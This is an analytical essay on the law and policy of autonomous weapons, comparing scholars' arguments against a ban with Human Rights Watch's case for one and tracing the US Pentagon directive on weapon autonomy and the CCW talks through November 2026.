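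Campaigners and some governments wanted the law to require "meaningful human control" of weapons. In 2014, Anderson, Waxman and Reisner had argued that the law should instead favour whichever does less harm, human or machine. Anderson and Waxman now added that the phrase "meaningful human control" hid a disagreement. The United States could say that its weapons already met the standard, campaigners could say that no autonomous weapon ever would, and other states could endorse it while secretly building such weapons.

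In the chapter, Anderson and Waxman were more sympathetic to the argument from human dignity. They accepted that there might be "something of genuine moral concern" when a machine alone decides on and carries out a killing, but thought dignity must give way at some point if the machine clearly kills fewer people.

### How the two pairs differ

Schmitt and Thurnher argued mainly from doctrine. They went through the rules one by one and concluded that existing restrictions were "sufficiently robust to safeguard humanitarian values". Anderson and Waxman relied on that work, and in Lawfare they credited them with showing this "in doctrinal detail". Anderson and Waxman's own argument was mostly about what states would do and how the law should adapt.

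The two positions partly overlap. Anderson and Waxman also call existing norms "sufficiently robust" in their Hoover essay, and Schmitt and Thurnher rejected a ban on grounds of policy and "operational good sense" as well as law. They thought giving up weapons that nobody yet understood would be irresponsible on national security grounds.

The two pairs differ more clearly on what to do next. Schmitt and Thurnher called for a better-informed legal debate but proposed no new process or institution. Anderson and Waxman thought the principles were sound but that nobody had worked out how to apply them to software. They wanted governments to start working this out at once because research decisions were already shaping future weapons.

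Anderson (2016) was firmer when he wrote alone in *Why the Hurry to Regulate Autonomous Weapon Systems–But Not Cyber-Weapons?*. He called a pre-emptive ban a moral mistake and put the burden of proof on those who wanted to replace the existing system of weapons reviews. He accepted that the reviews would need changes, such as probabilistic standards for acceptable error. He also asked why states were in a hurry to make a treaty on hypothetical weapons when they showed little interest in one on cyber-weapons, which already existed and were spreading. The comparison suggests that governments were inconsistent, but it does not show which policy was wrong.

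### The case for a ban

Human Rights Watch's *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014), written with the Harvard clinic, answers twelve arguments against a ban and cites both pairs of authors. Human Rights Watch argued that a treaty would be clearer than case-by-case reviews and would give every country the same rule, including those that do not review their weapons. It could also prohibit development and production, whereas the law of armed conflict deals mainly with use. Anderson and Waxman's plan has a gap here because it depends on careful reviews by states that may not carry them out.

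Human Rights Watch also expected the stigma attached to the weapons to lead many states outside the treaty to obey it. Anderson and Waxman similarly expected shared norms to make building unlawful weapons politically harder. Both a ban and informal standards would therefore be weaker if disapproval could not restrain hostile states. A ban has the advantage that a whole class of weapons is easier to condemn than one model that failed a technical test. But the stigma would be weaker if governments could plausibly deny that their weapons belonged to the class.

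Human Rights Watch was concerned about an arms race and wanted to stop development before it went too far or the weapons reached governments or armed groups with little regard for the law. Anderson and Waxman's point about civilian technology is a strong reply when it comes to components, but a treaty could still make it harder for arms companies to develop and sell finished weapons openly.

Human Rights Watch's best historical evidence concerns cluster munitions. Defenders of these weapons used to say that a force could lawfully fire them at a military target in an empty desert, but forces used them widely in populated areas. The example shows that civilians get little protection from the test for weapons unlawful per se, which a weapon passes if it has any lawful use. It does not prove that only a ban would have worked.

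The moral objection to autonomous weapons is that a machine should not decide who dies. Human Rights Watch cited a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans. Of those with an opinion, 68 percent overall and 73 percent of active-duty military personnel opposed fully autonomous weapons, though few respondents can have known much about them. Anderson objected that a right not to be targeted by a machine alone could conflict with the aim of reducing harm. Evidence about casualties could show how serious that conflict is, but not whether the right exists.

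### The precedent of blinding lasers

In 1995, states adopted a CCW protocol against lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, before anyone had deployed them. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' October 2014 *Statement to the UN General Assembly First Committee* cites the protocol as proof that a pre-emptive ban is achievable. In 2015, Human Rights Watch added the legal argument that, because opponents of the lasers had appealed to the Martens Clause, the principles of humanity and public conscience could justify banning another new weapon too.

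In a footnote, Schmitt and Thurnher dismissed the ban on permanently blinding lasers as a precedent. They called it the only contemporary example of a weapon being banned before it was used, and said that states gave up very little by accepting it because lasers that blind temporarily can generally do the same military job.

The protocol shows that states can prohibit a weapon in advance. Schmitt and Thurnher plausibly explain why they agreed to, and their explanation raises the question of whether autonomous weapons have an equally good substitute. Human-supervised weapons could replace them in many roles, but not where the enemy jams communications or the fighting is too fast for a supervisor. The lasers were also easier to define, because the protocol identifies them by what the maker designed them to do, while autonomy depends on how a force controls a weapon, which new software can change.

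Anderson and Waxman cited blinding lasers as evidence for their position, because Pentagon lawyers had rejected the lasers in a weapons review. But that review took place in the 1990s, the same decade a protocol banned blinding lasers, so it does not show that reviews would have been enough without a treaty.

### The predictions so far

Anderson and Waxman's forecast of gradual change has been fairly accurate so far. The weapons that Heller found in use in recent wars had a fully autonomous mode, so whether they acted autonomously could depend on a setting, which is the kind of blurred line Anderson and Waxman described. Sari expects autonomous targeting to spread further, which also fits their account.

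They were less accurate about timing. They expected full autonomy to remain rare for the foreseeable future, and they expected many early systems to fight other machines or operate where there were few civilians. Within about a decade, forces were using such weapons offensively in several wars. This weakens the case for a long wait, because in 2014 Anderson and colleagues described a "probably short-lived" opportunity to develop rules before armies fielded the weapons in large numbers.

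The hope that autonomous weapons will be more precise is much harder to assess, because a weapon's use in battle does not show that it spares civilians. Researchers would need to compare the harm from autonomous and human-controlled attacks on similar targets in similar conditions. The armed forces that could supply the figures have little incentive to publish them, and Anderson and Waxman wanted the United States to break this habit of secrecy.

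## What the arguments had to do with Pentagon policy and the UN talks

Anderson and Waxman wanted governments to write their own rules for autonomous weapons before negotiating any treaty. The United States had begun doing so by the time their Hoover essay came out. On 21 November 2012 the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, which Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) describes as the first policy announcement by any country on fully autonomous weapons. The directive binds the whole department, but the Pentagon can rewrite it because it is internal policy rather than a statute.

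### How the directive worked in 2012

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) has a central rule that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed so that the people who command and operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The glossary defines thirteen terms, including "operator", but not this phrase. The rule does not require a person to approve each attack, and a weapon that selects its own targets can satisfy it.

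How much scrutiny a weapon gets depends on how the military intends to use it. The directive lets three classes go through ordinary procurement without special approval:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected. If one is mounted on an unmanned platform and loses its link, it must not choose new targets.
- Human-supervised weapons that defend a crewed base, ship or vehicle against attacks that come very fast or in overwhelming numbers. They must not select people as targets.
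- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as in some forms of electronic attack.

Any other use needs approval from two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before the armed forces field the weapon. Schmitt and Thurnher's tank-hunting system would need both approvals. So would a drone designed to keep choosing targets after the enemy jams its link, although jamming was one of Thurnher's main reasons for wanting autonomous weapons.

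Before development, the three officials check that the design leaves room for human judgment and that the weapon will finish an attack within the time its commander intended, or else stop or ask for human input. Before fielding, they look at test results, training, and whether operators can understand the controls and switch functions on and off. Lawyers must complete a preliminary review before development is approved and a full review before fielding is approved. In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense could waive any of these requirements except legal review.

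This is close to what Anderson and Waxman asked for, but lawyers may still become involved later than the two wanted. Under a definition the Pentagon added in 2023, formal development of all but the largest programmes begins only after a review of the preliminary design. Engineers may have made many of the important choices by then.

The directive also requires US commanders to use a weapon in ways consistent with its design, testing and approval. This addresses a case that weapons law does not cover, in which a military reviews a weapon for use in deserts and later uses it in a town. But the rule binds only US forces, and only for as long as the Pentagon keeps it.

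In *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the ban campaigner Mark Gubrud (2012) wrote that the policy appeared "at first glance a stony rejection" of a broad ban. He thought it set a presumption that the United States would go ahead with autonomous weapons. The directive puts no class of autonomous weapon off limits, so Gubrud was nearer the truth than some news reports, which have claimed that US policy prohibits them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) corrects that claim.

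### The revision of January 2023

The Pentagon replaced the directive on 25 January 2023. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) keeps the definition of an autonomous weapon almost word for word and retains the undefined phrase about human judgment. It mainly changes the details of the review process.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised defences exempt from senior review | Those protecting crewed bases and platforms, if they do not select people as targets | Also those protecting uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and networked defences located away from the base; targets must be equipment |
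| Weapons with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes | No specific rule | Senior review, unless another exemption applies |
| Limits an attack must respect | Time | Time and geographic area |
| Changes to an approved weapon | New tests | New tests, plus a new senior review if the changes are substantial |
| Urgent waiver | Cannot cover legal review | No stated exception for legal review |

Under the rule on modes, a US weapon with a fully autonomous mode, like those Heller found in recent wars, now needs senior review even if it can also work semi-autonomously. Anderson and colleagues had argued that an observer could hardly tell whether a weapon had a human override. That is a serious problem for a treaty inspector but a much smaller one for the Pentagon, which can examine its own software.

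The new glossary also clarifies when a person has selected a target. A particular formation of tanks counts as a selected group, but a model of tank does not. A weapon sent to find and attack any tank of a certain model is therefore autonomous, even though a person chose the model.

Despite the change to the waiver, another paragraph still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews. Its wording is also firmer, since reviews "must" now address consistency with the law, where the 2012 text had "should ensure". But in an urgent case, the senior officials may no longer have to confirm that the review is complete.

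Other additions require the officials who approve a weapon for fielding to see evidence that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Those who approve its development must check that the plan for using it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Weapons that use AI must follow the department's 2020 ethical principles, one of which calls for the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

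Officials played the revision down, and one quoted on the DoD ManTech website called it "a clarification, not a major change". Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office that handles requests for senior review, told reporters that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon system, according to Breaking Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that little had changed, but objected that the Pentagon had again failed to clarify "appropriate levels of human judgment" and that the policy made it easier to develop and acquire autonomous weapons.

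Human Rights Watch also cited a 2019 finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review, the directive's most demanding procedure, in the seven years since the directive came out. The armed forces may have avoided weapons that needed the review, kept to the exempt classes, or held reviews in secret. Outsiders cannot tell which, so they cannot judge how strict the process is. Anderson and Waxman had warned against this secrecy.

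### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered another update. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and required annual reviews after that. It calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers", but also for systems that people can control and that comply with the law. In late July, Tan (2026) was still arguing about what the new version should contain in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 text may no longer be in force.

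The Pentagon must now notify Congress of any waiver and, within 30 days, of changes to the directive. It must also report every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the review process into law. The draft would also require a way to terminate an attack, records of how a system selected its targets, and a store of data on failures and near misses (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The House version leaves more to the Pentagon's discretion, and the Senate text may not make it into the final bill.

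In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. When the AI company Anthropic refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon took what Liang describes as unprecedented coercive action against it. This standard makes the legal argument matter more in practice, because a supplier held to it could not insist on the extra controls that Thurnher had recommended only as prudent.

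### Whether the authors influenced the directive

Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, according to the introduction to his commentary on the revision (Scharre 2023). It is unclear whether Thurnher, Schmitt, Anderson or Waxman advised the group. The case for their influence therefore depends on timing and on similarities between their arguments and the directive.

Thurnher's article came out only weeks before the directive, which left little time for it to affect a policy that several Pentagon offices would have had to agree on, though he may have shared his ideas earlier. Anderson and Waxman had more opportunity to influence the policy, since they circulated their draft in April. In *Pentagon Directive on "Autonomy in Weapon Systems"*, Wittes (2012) told Lawfare's readers about the new policy and mentioned that "Matt and Ken", apparently Waxman and Anderson,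 had been discussing the same subject. This shows that they were part of the public debate, but not that anyone at the Pentagon had consulted them.

Some of Thurnher's proposals resemble the directive's requirements. He wanted robots to stop and request guidance when something unexpected happens, and the directive requires a weapon to stop or seek human input if it cannot finish an attack in time. The directive also requires understandable controls and a way to switch functions off, similar to the human override he wanted, with clear information for whoever uses it. The 2023 limits on area and the test of rapid reprogramming also resemble his 2012 advice, though by then many people had been debating the subject for a decade.

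Most engineers would think of these precautions. The more distinctive parts of the two documents do not match. Thurnher suggested a preset limit on civilian casualties and a preference for using autonomous weapons in high-intensity wars, and the directive includes neither. The directive's main safeguard, approval by senior officials at two stages, is not among the control measures in his article.

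Legal review is the most obvious overlap between the four authors and the Pentagon, and there is good evidence that both drew on a shared source. The 2012 directive bases its legal reviews on existing department policies, including a 2003 policy on buying weapons and a 2006 policy on the law of war. Both policies are older than anything the four wrote on autonomous weapons. Thurnher worked under such policies as an Army lawyer, so he and the directive's drafters could easily have reached the same view separately.

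The directive's influence on the arguments is much easier to show than their influence on it. Anderson and Waxman took their definition from the directive and presented the directive as a step towards the national rules they wanted. Thurnher cites and defends it in his later work. The directive gave all four an official example of regulation without a ban, which made their position look less theoretical than it had in early 2012.

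### The talks in Geneva

In November 2013 the members of the CCW agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons the following May. They held two more, in 2015 and 2016, and then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which started work in 2017. The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

In 2019 the states in the UN talks adopted eleven guiding principles, affirming that the law of armed conflict applies fully to autonomous weapons, that humans remain responsible for using them, and that states must determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful. Anderson, Waxman and Reisner had wanted an international instrument to confirm the same points about existing law and reviews, and also to confirm that autonomous weapons are not inherently illegal. The principles do not include that last point. They are not binding, and supporters of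 a treaty could accept them as a first step, so their adoption did not settle the dispute.

The US government set out its position in two papers in 2018, which the Congressional Research Service quotes. In the March paper, on humanitarian benefits, the government argued that automating the identification, selection and engagement of targets can make attacks more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. Anderson and Waxman had made much the same argument since 2012, though more tentatively. Neither the March paper's argument nor their Libya example shows that removing the human would spare more civilians.

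The directive does not define the "appropriate" level of human judgment. The August paper calls "appropriate" a "flexible term" and explains that the right level varies with the weapon, the type of war and even the function within a weapon. The Congressional Research Service adds that this judgment means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control. Schmitt and Thurnher had defended autonomous weapons on nearly the same basis in 2013, arguing that humans make their decision when they program the weapon and order its launch.

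A flexible standard is reasonable for a policy that covers both missile defences and armed drones, but it is also very hard to fail. Anderson and Waxman had predicted that the United States could say its weapons already met a requirement of "meaningful human control", and it could claim "appropriate" judgment even more easily.

Their plan called for publicly stated principles and standards shared among allies. The closest match came outside the CCW with the State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which dates from November 2023. A year later, 58 states had endorsed it. The government did what they had recommended, but again this doesn't show that their recommendation influenced the decision.

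A simpler explanation for US policy in Geneva is that states that expect to gain from a weapon tend to oppose limits on it, as Anderson and Waxman predicted. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic lists ten countries that are investing heavily in autonomous weapons and have consistently resisted a binding treaty since 2014. They include China, Iran and Russia as well as the United States, and American law professors are unlikely to have shaped Iranian or Russian policy. The four authors may have given US officials better arguments for a position those officials would have held anyway.

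### Prohibit some, regulate the rest

Many states now propose a treaty that falls between a complete ban and no new rules. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict and regulate all others.

Under Schmitt and Thurnher's reading of the law, the prohibition would add very little, because almost any autonomous weapon has some lawful use. States that read the law more strictly would expect the prohibition to cover more weapons, so the two groups could sign the same text and disagree about what it forbids. A treaty could avoid this by naming the forbidden types, such as weapons that select people as targets. The US directive is already stricter about those, because its exemption for lethal defensive weapons covers only attacks on equipment.

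The regulations would probably have more effect, and the two sides are closer on them than they were in 2012. Anderson, Waxman and Reisner had accepted that an international instrument might eventually contain such rules, for example a required kill switch. The two sides now disagree mainly about whether the rules should be binding and how soon states should adopt them.

By September 2026 the expert group had agreed by consensus on the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to a United Nations transcript. Its members had settled some of the content but not whether the instrument would be a treaty. The CCW's review conference in November was to decide what to do next.

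### The decision of November 2026

Seven countries, publicly led by Brazil, Austria and others, asked the conference to start negotiating a rulebook. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules on a short timetable, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report that The News International carried.

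On 21 November the conference agreed to develop rules within two years, without deciding whether they would be legally binding. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes the agreement as a commitment to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that others might view it less positively. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots lamented a "watered-down mandate".

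The result could therefore still be a binding treaty, which the United States opposed. But every member, including the United States, kept a veto. If the talks fail in 2028, the states that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as others did with anti-personnel landmines in 1997. They would no longer need the consent of the United States or Russia, but those two countries would probably not sign, which was Anderson and Waxman's main practical objection to a ban.
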